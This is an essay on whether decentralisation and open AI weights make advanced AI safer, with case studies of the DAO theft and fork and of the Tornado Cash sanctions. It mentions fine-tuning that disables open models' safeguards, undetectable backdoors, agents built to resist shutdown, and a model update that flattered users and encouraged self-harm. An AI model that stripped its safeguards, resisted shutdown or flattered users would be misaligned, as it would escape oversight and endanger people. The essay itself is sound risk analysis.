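# Open-source AI and decentralised technology: does blockchain-style openness make advanced AI safer?

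## What decentralisation protects against, and how that applies to AI

In computing, decentralisation means spreading control of a system over many parties so that none can direct it alone. The best-known example is the blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers keep and no single party can alter. Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009, was the first widely used blockchain. Ethereum, which followed in 2015, can also run programs. Supporters say these systems are safer because they have no owner, which means there is no head office to raid and nobody can freeze an account.

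Some of the same people now make this argument about AI. A few companies hold the most capable models, and anyone who gained control of one of those companies would also control its models. They argue that this danger would largely disappear if nobody owned advanced AI and everybody could run it. But blockchains protect mainly against a minority of participants who break the rules, and they do it by outvoting them. If an AI model is capable of severe harm, one ill-intentioned person with a copy might be enough to cause it, and other users couldn't stop that person by outvoting them.

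### Blockchains and AI models

A blockchain stores its record in batches, or blocks. Each block carries a short mathematical fingerprint of the block before it, so anyone who changes an old entry has to redo every later block. The computers in the network also need a way to agree on which block comes next. Ethereum relies on validators, participants that check and approve new entries. Each validator has to lock up some ether, the network's currency, as a deposit or "stake". According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a guide on the Ethereum project's website, the network can destroy that deposit if the validator acts dishonestly. A smart contract is a program that sits on a blockchain and runs as written whenever someone calls it. For example, it might hold two people's bets and pay the winner without a bookmaker.

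Both networks are permissionless, meaning open to anyone without approval or registration. They also aim for censorship resistance, meaning that no party can block a valid transaction or user. The usual alternative is single-point control, where one party can change, restrict or stop a system, as a bank can with its own ledger. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by academic and industry blockchain researchers, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) informally define decentralisation as the absence of meaningful control by any one entity or small cluster of entities. They also warn that many projects are decentralised in name only.

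An AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the model produces useful output, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through servers run by the developer or a partner.

People often call open-weight models "open source", but that term strictly means more. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI that requires freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must therefore supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent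 system". Most leading releases fall short because they leave out the training pipeline and the data, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. (Their framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models.) These omissions make it much harder to check how a model was made, but they do little to hinder misuse, because the weights are enough for that.

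### What "decentralised AI" can mean

The phrase covers at least three arrangements, and people often use an argument for one of them to defend another.

Open weights concern who holds the finished model. OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss-120b by itself and then published the weights. Decentralised training concerns who makes the model. Computers with different owners train it together over the internet, and the owners may or may not publish the result. Decentralised operation concerns who runs a model or an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools). If an agent runs on machines that no single party controls, there may be nobody who can switch it off. But if it depends on a closed model behind a company's servers, the company can stop it by refusing its requests.

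Allen and colleagues distinguish "intelligence autonomy", the ability to act on perception and learning instead of following fixed rules, from "execution autonomy", which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A smart contract can have high execution autonomy and no intelligence autonomy. Today's AI agents are usually closer to the reverse, since an administrator can turn off the servers they run on. The survey lists unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with decentralised technology.

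In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, a position paper from the MIT Media Lab, Singh, Lu and colleagues instead distinguish between decentralised data, computation and coordination. One of their main examples is healthcare, where privacy rules keep patient records in separate hospitals. They think neither blockchains nor open-source software is sufficient for their aims, because machine learning also needs data and hardware that the owners cannot simply publish. Little in their proposal requires giving a dangerous model to strangers, so objections to open weights mostly don't apply to it, and its merits do little to support open weights.

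### The case for having no owner

Put as premises, the argument for decentralisation runs roughly like this:

1. No attacker can take the system over by coercing, buying or hacking a single party.
2. Anyone can inspect the system.
3. Users who dislike where it is going can leave, or copy it and run their own version.

Supporters conclude that such a system is harder to abuse, and so safer.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argues that decentralised systems are harder to coerce in an essay that the Foundation for Economic Education republished as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. Suppose a system is kept honest by a $50 million deposit, which its holder would lose by cheating. If one person holds the deposit, an attacker can threaten that person's life, and the deposit no longer deters cheating. If ten people hold it, the attacker has to threaten all ten at once. Buterin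 adds that separate components seldom fail together by accident, and that scattered participants find it harder to conspire against everyone else.

He also acknowledges where this reasoning fails. Four jet engines are safer than one, unless a rogue employee built the same fault into all four. A blockchain has that problem if all its computers run the same software, or if most of its computing power is in one country whose government decides to seize it. *Decentralisation in the blockchain space*, a glossary entry in the journal Internet Policy Review, cites research showing that decentralisation done naively can multiply the ways to attack a system.

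With those caveats, the premise about coercion applies to AI, and it holds almost completely for open weights. Once thousands of people have a model, a thief who breaks into the developer's network gets no part of that model that wasn't already free to download. Singh and colleagues argue that spreading control reduces the risk of catastrophic failure from one compromised component, and a closed model is the kind of target they have in mind.

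Inspection carries over less well to AI, because a programmer can read a smart contract line by line but nobody can read billions of model weights that way. Allen and colleagues note that even with full access to the weights, there is no generally effective way to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted during training. A blockchain entry describing a model's training data doesn't prove that the description is true, either. Access still helps, because some research on how models work internally needs the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, also credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

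On a blockchain, leaving and copying can mean a hard fork, a change to the rules that splits the chain from the old version, which anyone may keep running. Open weights make this much easier, because a user who dislikes the developer's latest update can just keep the old file. But users who object to safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, have the same freedom. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models (trained them a little further) specifically to disable their safeguards.

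### Honest majorities

A blockchain needs enough of its participants, by number or by resources, to follow the rules, but not all of them. This requirement is called the honest-majority assumption.

In Bitcoin the resource is computing power. Computers race to solve a puzzle by trial and error, the winner adds the next block, and the network accepts the chain with the most work behind it. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that set out the design, the pseudonymous Nakamoto states that honest participants must control more computing power than any cooperating group of attackers. The smaller their majority, the longer someone who receives a payment has to wait for further blocks to be added after it. Nakamoto calculated that pushing the chance of a reversal below one in a thousand takes 5 blocks if the attacker has 10% of the computing power, 24 at 30% and 340 at 45%, while at 50% or more no wait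 is long enough.

Ethereum counts stake instead. Validators holding two thirds of all the stake must vote for a block to finalise it, which makes it permanent for practical purposes, so anyone with more than a third can delay finalisation by abstaining. The table compares the main thresholds in *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, from the project's documentation, with Bitcoin's and with the case of an open-weight model.

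| What the attacker controls | What that allows |
|---|---|
| More than half of Bitcoin's computing power | Taking back its own recent payments |
| More than a third of Ethereum's stake | Stopping new blocks from becoming final |
| More than half of Ethereum's stake | Blocking chosen transactions and reordering recent blocks |
| Two thirds of Ethereum's stake | Rewriting blocks that were already final |
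| One copy of an open-weight model | Anything the model can do, with or without its safeguards |

An attacker who crosses one of the blockchain thresholds still cannot mint coins at will or empty other people's accounts, because the other computers check every transaction and reject invalid ones. The network can also recover. If validators holding a third of the stake go offline to stall Ethereum, the protocol gradually drains their deposits until the remaining validators again hold two thirds of the stake. The Ethereum project estimates that a majority stake would cost an attacker just under $19 billion. If someone did buy one, users could agree to abandon the captured chain and continue on an honest one. This would be messy, and some innocent users would lose money, but it would also leave the attacker with coins that few people wanted.

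Open weights have no such mechanisms, and a distinction in Buterin's FEE essay helps explain why. He describes a blockchain as politically decentralised, because no one controls it, and architecturally decentralised, because it runs on many computers, but logically centralised, because those computers maintain one agreed state and behave like a single machine. A majority can defend that state and, if necessary, repair it. Copies of a model share no state, so even a million well-behaved users have no direct control over what the next one does. If a model can help one person do severe harm, safety against misuse can depend on every holder with the skill to use it that way.

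Suppose each of 100 parties has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. If they are validators with equal stakes, serious trouble starts when more than a third are corrupt, and the chance of that is below one in a billion. If they hold copies of a dangerous model, a single corrupt party can cause trouble, and the chance that there is at least one is 99.997%. As the number of parties grows, the first probability approaches zero while the second approaches 100%.

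The developer of an open model also cannot intervene after release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from a single site.

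This matters mainly if open models are capable enough to be dangerous. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, advanced open models tend to trail the best closed models by only several months. Open models are therefore likely to have the capabilities that worry closed developers this year fairly soon.

### The arithmetic of misuse

Suppose *n* people hold a model that could do severe harm, and each independently misuses it in a given year with probability *p*. Any one holder refrains with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one misuse in the year is what remains:

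1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 100,000 holders, this comes to about 63% if *p* is 1 in 100,000, and about 1% if *p* is 1 in 10 million. Over ten years, if nothing else changes, the first figure rises to nearly 100% and the second to about 10%.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *p*. Measuring it would be very hard, because no survey or background check could distinguish someone with a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing a model from someone with a 1 in 10 million chance. Yet a disaster would happen most years at the higher probability and once a century at the lower one.

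Keeping the model closed has a risk of its own. Let *q* be the yearly chance that someone captures the central controller, or that the controller abuses its own power. The comparison is then between two expected losses per year:

*n* · *p* · *H*(misuse) for open weights, against *q* · *H*(capture) for a closed model

where *H* is the size of the harm in each case. Capture could well be the larger harm, since whoever took over a leading developer would get its strongest models along with the computing power to run a great many copies. Say it is ten times as bad as a single misuse, and say *q* is 2%. The closed model then carries an expected yearly loss equal to 0.2 misuses. Open release to 100,000 people carries a loss of 1 misuse at the higher value of *p*, five times worse than staying closed. At the lower value it carries 0.01, which is twenty times better. The two options break even when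 *p* is about 1 in 500,000.

So the blockchain supporters' instinct about central control could be right for one AI model and badly wrong for another. Telling which depends on quantities that people mostly guess at, and on a formula that is too simple in several ways.

The formula wrongly treats holders as independent. Tse and colleagues point out that one person can strip a model's safeguards and pass the altered copy to many others, and that a flaw in a popular base model spreads to everything built on it. Such correlation makes misuse come in clusters. In the extreme case where either all 100,000 holders misuse the model or none do, the yearly chance of any misuse falls from 63% to 1 in 100,000, but any misuse would involve every holder at once. The expected number of misuses stays the same.

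Holders also differ widely in skill and motive. A hundred capable people who each have a 1% chance of misusing a model contribute as many expected misuses as 100,000 people who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance. Download counts are a poor guide to *n* because they don't reflect these differences and because one automated system may download the same file many times. Tse and colleagues think the largest open models mainly help well-resourced attackers, since running and modifying them takes substantial hardware and expertise. That makes *n* much smaller, at least while the hardware stays expensive.

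One benefit of open weights that Tse and colleagues list is that defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own machines to find software flaws and respond to attacks. If defenders stop nine attempts in ten, the expected loss from misuse falls by 90%. In the formula, the hope that many good AIs would keep a bad one in check amounts to a claim that defenders would stop a large share of attempts.

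The comparison also wrongly assumes that each option removes the other's risk entirely. People misuse closed models too, and companies that release one model openly may keep a stronger one to themselves. Strictly, *p* should count only marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. If a single misuse were so bad that there was little left to lose, multiplying by *n* · *p* would overstate the loss, and the probability of at least one misuse would be a better figure.

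### Four questions for any system

Better estimates of *p* and *q* may take a long time. Meanwhile, four questions that do not require estimates can largely distinguish the cases where the argument for blockchains applies to AI from those where it does not.

- Who can act alone? On a healthy blockchain almost nobody can do anything important without the agreement of others. With a closed model the developer can, and so can whoever captures the developer. With open weights every capable holder can.
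- Who can stop the system? Sometimes it is one company, and sometimes a majority of validators. Sometimes it is nobody. A system that no tyrant can shut down is also one that no rescuer can shut down, so the answer has to cover both.
- Can the harm be undone? A community can sometimes reverse a theft of digital money, because the money is only an entry in a record its members share. It cannot reverse deaths, and it cannot recall a file from every computer that has a copy.
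- Do defenders gain as much as attackers? *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, notes that the same AI capabilities can strengthen cybersecurity and biosecurity and also speed up attacks in both. The balance may well differ between the two. A defender who finds a software flaw first can often fix it within days, whereas a vaccine against a new pathogen has to go through trials and factories before it protects anyone.

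## The DAO theft of 2016 and the fork that reversed it

An honest majority keeps a blockchain's rules in force. In June 2016 someone took about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, without breaking any of those rules. The majority chose to make an exception, and investors began getting their money back five weeks after the theft. The episode is good evidence that a network with no owner can repair a disaster, but the repair depended on some unusual luck.

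### The flaw and the waiting period

The fund was called The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", a body whose rules are smart contracts. A start-up called Slock.it wrote the code. Investors sent in ether and received tokens that let them vote on what to fund. The fund had no managers or directors. By May 2016 it held ether worth more than $150 million. Under its terms, the code on the blockchain overrode any description of it in words.

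Investors who disliked the fund's direction could "split" from it, taking their share into a new fund with the same code, known as a child DAO. The split function did its steps in the wrong order. It sent the investor's ether to the child fund, then paid any rewards due, and only then set the investor's balance to zero. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be a program that runs when the payment arrives. The attacker's program called the split function again at that point, before the balance was set to zero. Someone entitled to 100 ether could repeat this thirty times within one transaction and collect 3,000.

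Programmers already knew about this kind of flaw. CIO's *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions* reports that people had publicised it more than a week before the theft, and that Slock.it had assured investors on 12 June that The DAO's money was not at risk. The theft began five days later. Estimates of the loss vary from about $50 million to $76 million, partly because the price of ether fell sharply as the news spread.

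Buterin announced the attack the same day, in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016). He wrote that Ethereum itself was working normally and that the attacker could not withdraw the ether for about 27 days. The delay was written into the code to give other investors who had voted for the same split time to join the new child fund, not to catch thieves.

Volunteers also used the time to exploit the same flaw, draining most of the remaining ether into child funds they controlled before attackers could take it. They ended up with roughly twice as much as the thief.

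### The freeze that failed

The first plan was a soft fork, a tightening of the rules that takes effect once a majority of miners enforce it. In 2016 Ethereum still relied on miners, who compete using computing power, as in Bitcoin. They would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs, freezing the stolen ether while people debated what to do next.

Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, explained how miners would vote. Each miner can slightly adjust the cap on how much computation fits in a block. Supporters of the freeze would lower the cap from 4.7 million units, and the freeze would begin if the cap was at or below 4 million at a chosen block about six days later. The freeze would also affect innocent people who had split from the fund, so the developers proposed a later patch to release them from it.

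Four days after that announcement, the plan failed. Ethereum charges for every step of computation so nobody can clog the network for free. But a miner often cannot tell whether a transaction will touch The DAO without running it. An attacker could therefore submit a long computation that touched The DAO only at the end, and the miner would do all the work, reject the transaction and collect no fee. Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, warned that this could slow the network and keep out legitimate transactions, and Hacking Distributed (2016) explained how such attacks would work. Lange suggested that miners vote against the freeze until someone found a better solution. He did not think this was urgent, because no money could leave the affected funds before 14 July.

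So even a willing majority could not safely block one program by this method.

### The vote and the hard fork

The second plan was a hard fork. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) specified that new software would transfer all the ether in a list of accounts to a recovery contract, where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. Wilcke wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind the main software, nor any other single body could make this decision. The developers would instead consult carbonvote, an online poll that weighted votes by the ether each voter held. Its result would determine the default setting for the fork in Geth, a widely used program for running Ethereum.

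According to *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019), 87.28% of the vote favoured the fork, but the vote represented only a small fraction of all ether. Users who updated their software would join the fork unless they overrode the default.

Miners also had reasons to follow one another. Ethpool, a pool of miners who shared their earnings, voted 65% against supporting the fork, but supported it anyway because the other large pools were doing so and coins mined on a deserted chain might be worthless. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners were on the new chain when the fork took effect on 20 July. The share who thought the fork was right was probably smaller.

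The software moved about 12 million ether, including what the volunteers had rescued. Investors had withdrawn about 43% of the money within hours, by CoinDesk's count. *EIP-779* by Detrio (2017), the formal record of the change, notes that the fork did not change Ethereum's rules and only moved balances between accounts. The fork did not rewind the chain, so other people's transactions from the previous five weeks stood.

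The fork came six days after the date Lange had given, and the stolen ether was still in place. The child fund had inherited rules that required at least a week of debate before another split and two weeks before an ordinary payment. These delays mattered because the developers had fixed the list of accounts about a week ahead, so any ether that left those accounts before the fork would have escaped it.

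A minority kept running the old chain, under the name Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. Everyone who had held ether before the fork now had coins on both chains, as Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork*. But a payment on one chain was often valid on the other, so a recipient could copy it across and collect twice. The Ethereum Classic declaration of independence (2016) complains that exchanges and thousands of users lost coins because the Ethereum Foundation failed to prevent this.

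### "Code is law"

Soon after the theft, someone claiming to be the attacker wrote in a letter that they had used a feature of the contract and rightfully owned the ether. CryptoCoinsNews reported that Buterin doubted the letter's digital signature, so it may have been a hoax. But the argument does not depend on who wrote it, because the DAO's own terms had put the code above anyone's account of what it was meant to do.

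Arvicco (2016), in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, argues that the blockchain's transactions should stand and that courts should deal with the thief. The paper compares the finality of those transactions to gravity, which makes a piano fall when someone pushes it out of a window but doesn't make the push legal. If the community reverses thefts itself, it needs someone to decide which transactions count as theft, under what law and with what right of appeal. If it reverses one theft without such a system, victims with influential friends get help that others don't, and courts may start to demand further reversals.

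The worry about influential friends had some basis. Fortune (2016) described opponents' complaint that prominent people lobbying for the fork had invested their own money in The DAO. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity*, a 2025 paper, describes the fork as an emergency intervention by a fairly small group with technical and economic influence, then ratified when miners, exchanges and users adopted it.

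Supporters of the fork could reply that the courts were not much of an alternative, because the attacker was anonymous and no judge could edit the ledger. Myers, in *"Code Is Law" Shall Be The Whole Of The Law*, adds that once people had to choose which version to run, their choice determined which code was law, on Ethereum Classic as well. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Arvicco, since a policy of never intervening at least needs no judge. A better defence of the fork is that dissenters could leave with their coins and, unlike a bank's customers, keep a copy of the system whose decision they rejected.

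Such rescues have not become routine on Ethereum. Blockworks' *'Code is law,' revisited* calls the DAO fork the network's only real contentious hard fork. When Buterin later asked on Twitter how large a theft would justify another, most respondents said that no amount would, according to The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork*. Poll respondents are hardly a representative sample, but what the network has done since fits their answer.

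### Later reversals and refusals

In November 2017 a user took control of some shared code and destroyed it. Hundreds of wallets made by the company Parity depended on that code, and about 514,000 ether became unusable. In some ways this was an easier case for a fork than The DAO. Nobody could move the ether, so there was no deadline, and restoring it would have taken nothing from anyone else. Yet when supporters proposed a fork in 2018, a majority opposed it in a vote weighted by coins, and the ether is still stuck. One likely reason is that far fewer people stood to gain. The Parity wallets held about 0.5% of all ether, compared with about 14% for The DAO.

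In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. Some people called for a rollback, but Ethereum developers explained why it was impractical. The main obstacle was time, because the thieves had started moving the ether through many accounts almost immediately, with no waiting period to stop them. Rewinding the chain would also have cancelled a great many honest transactions, including one side of trades whose other side had taken place elsewhere.

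Smaller networks can act faster. In May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui had just over a hundred validators, and within hours enough of them had refused the attacker's transactions to freeze about $162 million. They later voted to return the frozen money. The attacker had already moved about $60 million to Ethereum, where Sui's validators could not freeze it.

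Validators of Cronos, a blockchain backed by the company Crypto.com, went further after a $74 million theft in August 2026. They discarded 11,000 blocks, erasing nearly two hours of everyone's transactions, according to *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026). The same month, Harmony, another blockchain, announced a rollback after someone forged trillions of its coins, according to *Harmony Protocol Plans Network Rollback After Token Forgery Exploit* (Faridi, 2026). A group that can arrange a rollback within hours or days is useful after a theft, but a government or a criminal could try to coerce it, so this speed requires giving up some of the protection that decentralisation is supposed to provide.

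Some assets have a controller of their own, whatever blockchain they sit on. When thieves took $6.43 billion from the exchange Binance in autumn 2026, about 44% of it was soon out of their reach, according to figures from the analytics firm Elliptic in Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). Tether and Circle, companies that issue digital dollars, blocked balances within an hour. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council with emergency powers, and it moved assets without needing the thieves' key. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, points out that those powers raise questions about how decentralised Arbitrum is. By contrast, the largest part of a $351.6 million theft from the exchange Bitget in September was in XRP, a digital currency that nobody can freeze, as Daodu (2026) explains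 in *Who Can Freeze the XRP Stolen in Bitget's $351.6 Million Hack?*

### What a ledger can undo

Ether is only an entry in a shared record, so changing the entries was nearly all that was needed to repay The DAO's investors. If the thief had bought a car with some of the ether before the fork, the community could have taken that ether back from the dealer, but the thief would have kept the car and the dealer would have borne the loss.

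Copies of an AI model don't depend on a shared record, so the other holders have no entry to change. A blockchain could record that someone's licence had ended, but an ordinary computer could still run the file without checking that record. There is also no equivalent of The DAO's 27-day delay. A downloaded model can be used and copied at once, which is why nobody can now recall the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. A developer can build in a delay only before releasing a model.

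A fork could in principle return ether stolen using AI if the ether was not moved for a month, but it could not cure infections from a pathogen made using AI.

A fork might give a blockchain's community some control over an AI agent that keeps its money there. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about agents that outlive their owners, observes that halting one rogue contract in 2016 took a contested fork of the entire network. That fork emptied The DAO's accounts but left its code in place. A community could empty an agent's wallet in the same way, and the agent would then be unable to pay for computing until somebody sent it more money. The community would first have to agree to the fork, which would be much harder if the target were a program with many lawful users, such as Tornado Cash, which sanctions could not switch off.

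## Tornado Cash, a program that sanctions could not switch off

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that makes payments hard to trace. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Earlier sanctions had targeted people, companies and countries, but the core of Tornado Cash was code that nobody could remove, not even its developers. Use fell by about 72% after the sanctions, but the code kept running.

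### How the mixer works

Ethereum's record is public, so anyone who connects an address to a person can see every payment that address has made or received. Tornado Cash is a mixer, which hides this trail by pooling many people's money. It has separate pools for fixed amounts, such as 1 ether or 100 ether. A user deposits one of these amounts and keeps a secret code. Later the user proves mathematically that they know the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the pool pays out to a new address. An observer with no other clues has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit if the pool holds 1,000 deposits, but can match it with certainty if the pool holds only one.

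A new address has no ether to pay Ethereum's transaction fee, and sending it some from an old address would link the two again. Third parties called relayers solve this by paying the fee and keeping part of the withdrawal.

People have ordinary reasons to want this. *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024), the appeals court opinion that later went against the Treasury, describes several users who had sued. Tyler Almeida used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift and target him. Kevin Vitale started using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency activity to his physical address.

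A group of developers including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov launched Tornado Cash in 2019. At first they could update the pools. In 2020, more than 1,100 people took part in a "trusted setup ceremony", each adding random data to the numbers on which the proofs depend, so that forging a proof would have required all of them to cheat. The developers then locked the code permanently, giving up their power to update the pools.

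Parts of Tornado Cash could still change, including the website and the register of relayers, and holders of a token called TORN could vote on some optional features. *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), reports that an attacker took over the voting system in May 2023 and the price of TORN fell 40%. But controlling the votes gave the attacker no power over the pools, so the protection that supporters of ownerless systems have in mind worked in this case.

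### The sanctions and the appeal

In *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), the Treasury stated that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group. The $7 billion probably includes a lot of lawful money. The three thefts named in the announcement total about $560 million, and Willett cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the funds sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to laundering. Still, even the smaller sum is serious, because North Korea spends money from such thefts on nuclear weapons and missiles.

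The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with the Tornado Cash website and 37 smart contracts, at least 20 of which nobody could change. The main websites went down, and some exchanges began blocking transactions that involved the listed addresses. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed the project's source code, then restored it after the Treasury explained that people could still read and discuss it. Someone also sent small amounts of ether through Tornado Cash to the public addresses of celebrities. They could not refuse the payments, even though Americans weren't supposed to receive them.

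Six users sued the Treasury. A district court in Texas ruled against them in August 2023, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. The case depended on the meaning of "property" in a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. Willett, writing for the court, reasoned that property must be something that can be owned and that an owner can normally keep other people out, whereas nobody can keep anyone out of the Tornado Cash pools.

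The Treasury replied that its own definition of property covered contracts and services. Willett rejected both arguments. A contract needs at least two parties, and a user who sends ether to a pool has only software on the other side. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to whoever puts in a coin, but a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it. Willett also held that services involve human effort, and that the pools are closer to a tool someone uses to provide a service.

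The decision did not settle whether the Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation, or block contracts that someone can still alter. Willett acknowledged that leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions law has real downsides, but left it to Congress to change the law. Until Congress does, the ruling gives developers an awkward incentive to destroy their own ability to stop a program, because sanctions may reach a program they can still stop.

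The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, as it told the district court in a *Notice* (2025). It also delisted the website, which the ruling did not require. It gave as its reason a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise, as quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was still deeply concerned about North Korean hacking and laundering, according to Axios' *Treasury delists crypto privacy tool from sanctions list* (2025).

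The Treasury then argued that the delisting had made the lawsuit moot. The plaintiffs objected because they wanted a judgment, as Paul Hastings explains in *A Whirlwind of Change*. In April the district court issued one, holding that the sanctions were unlawful.

### The developers

The appeals court's ruling had protected the code but not its developers. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* points out that the ruling largely did not affect criminal prosecution. Semenov stayed on the sanctions list when Tornado Cash came off it, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. A Dutch court had already convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison.

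Storm went on trial in New York in July 2025. Prosecutors focused on the services the developers kept running after they locked the pools, such as the website and the relayer system. In 2022 the developers had made the website block sanctioned addresses, but determined users could still reach the pools without it. Storm's lawyers argued that he never held any customer's money, but the judge had ruled before the trial that the law on money transmission does not require control of the money.

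On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Two weeks later Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said the department would not bring new charges of unlicensed money transmitting over software that is truly decentralised, only automates transactions between users, and gives nobody else custody of their assets.

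Storm's case continued after that statement. He asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the two undecided charges. They have also cited an appeals court decision that upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated a mixer called Bitcoin Fog. That appeal dealt with where the trial took place and how reliable the forensic evidence was, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The decision therefore bears only indirectly on whether developers are answerable for code they can no longer change.

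What happens to Storm will not alter the pools. The threat of prison can influence developers only while they still control the program, so it may deter someone from building the next Tornado Cash but cannot stop this one. Liability for AI developers, which Buterin favours in some form, would have the same limit once a model's weights were public.

### What the sanctions achieved

Brownworth and colleagues examined Ethereum transactions involving all four of Tornado Cash's ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023. The table shows weekly averages before and after the sanctions. The figures for new addresses roughly measure how many different people used the service.

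| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

This before-and-after comparison has no similar, unsanctioned mixer as a control. Some of the decline may have come from the 2022 slump in cryptocurrency markets. But use dropped sharply right after the announcement, and the total value of TORN fell about 60% within days, so the sanctions were very likely the main cause.

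Pool balances recovered better. After an initial rush of withdrawals, balances in the three smaller pools grew until their average was higher than before the sanctions. This comparison slightly overstates the recovery because the baseline includes early 2020, when the service was new. The largest pool, for deposits of 100 ether, did not recover. It held about 4,300 ether less on average than before, while the other three together held about 2,400 more. Brownworth and colleagues suggest that small users still found the service attractive, while the largest pool may have had too few users left to hide among.

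A launderer with a lot of money needs that crowd. At ether's spring 2022 price of roughly $3,000, the Lazarus Group's $455 million would have made about 1,500 deposits of 100 ether. After the sanctions, all the pools together received about 300 deposits a week, so a thief laundering that much would have had to spread the deposits over a long time or account for most of the deposits in the pools.

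Brownworth and colleagues also studied whether Ethereum itself resisted the sanctions. Since late 2022, most validators have left the assembly of blocks to specialists called builders, who choose the transactions. The validator whose turn it is then picks one of the finished blocks. For a year after the sanctions, the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose. In August 2023 the district court ruled for the Treasury, and by the end of that month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun leaving out Tornado Cash transactions.

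The builders that still accepted Tornado Cash transactions were enough to keep it running. Among the large builders in the study, nearly all of these transactions now went through Titan Builder, which had made 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks since February. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if one block in ten is open to a transaction, the average wait is two minutes. At one block in a hundred, it would be 20 minutes, which is inconvenient for a shop purchase but hardly an obstacle to money laundering. To block Tornado Cash completely, censors would have needed practically every builder, or a majority of validators willing to reject any block that contained its transactions. Brownworth and colleagues saw no attempt to reject blocks in this way.

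A small minority of willing participants is enough to get a transaction onto Ethereum, even though the network's security depends on an honest majority. Brownworth and colleagues call this resistance to censorship fragile because so few builders were providing it. That seems right as a warning, but the block-building market is open, so a new builder could have entered if Titan had left.

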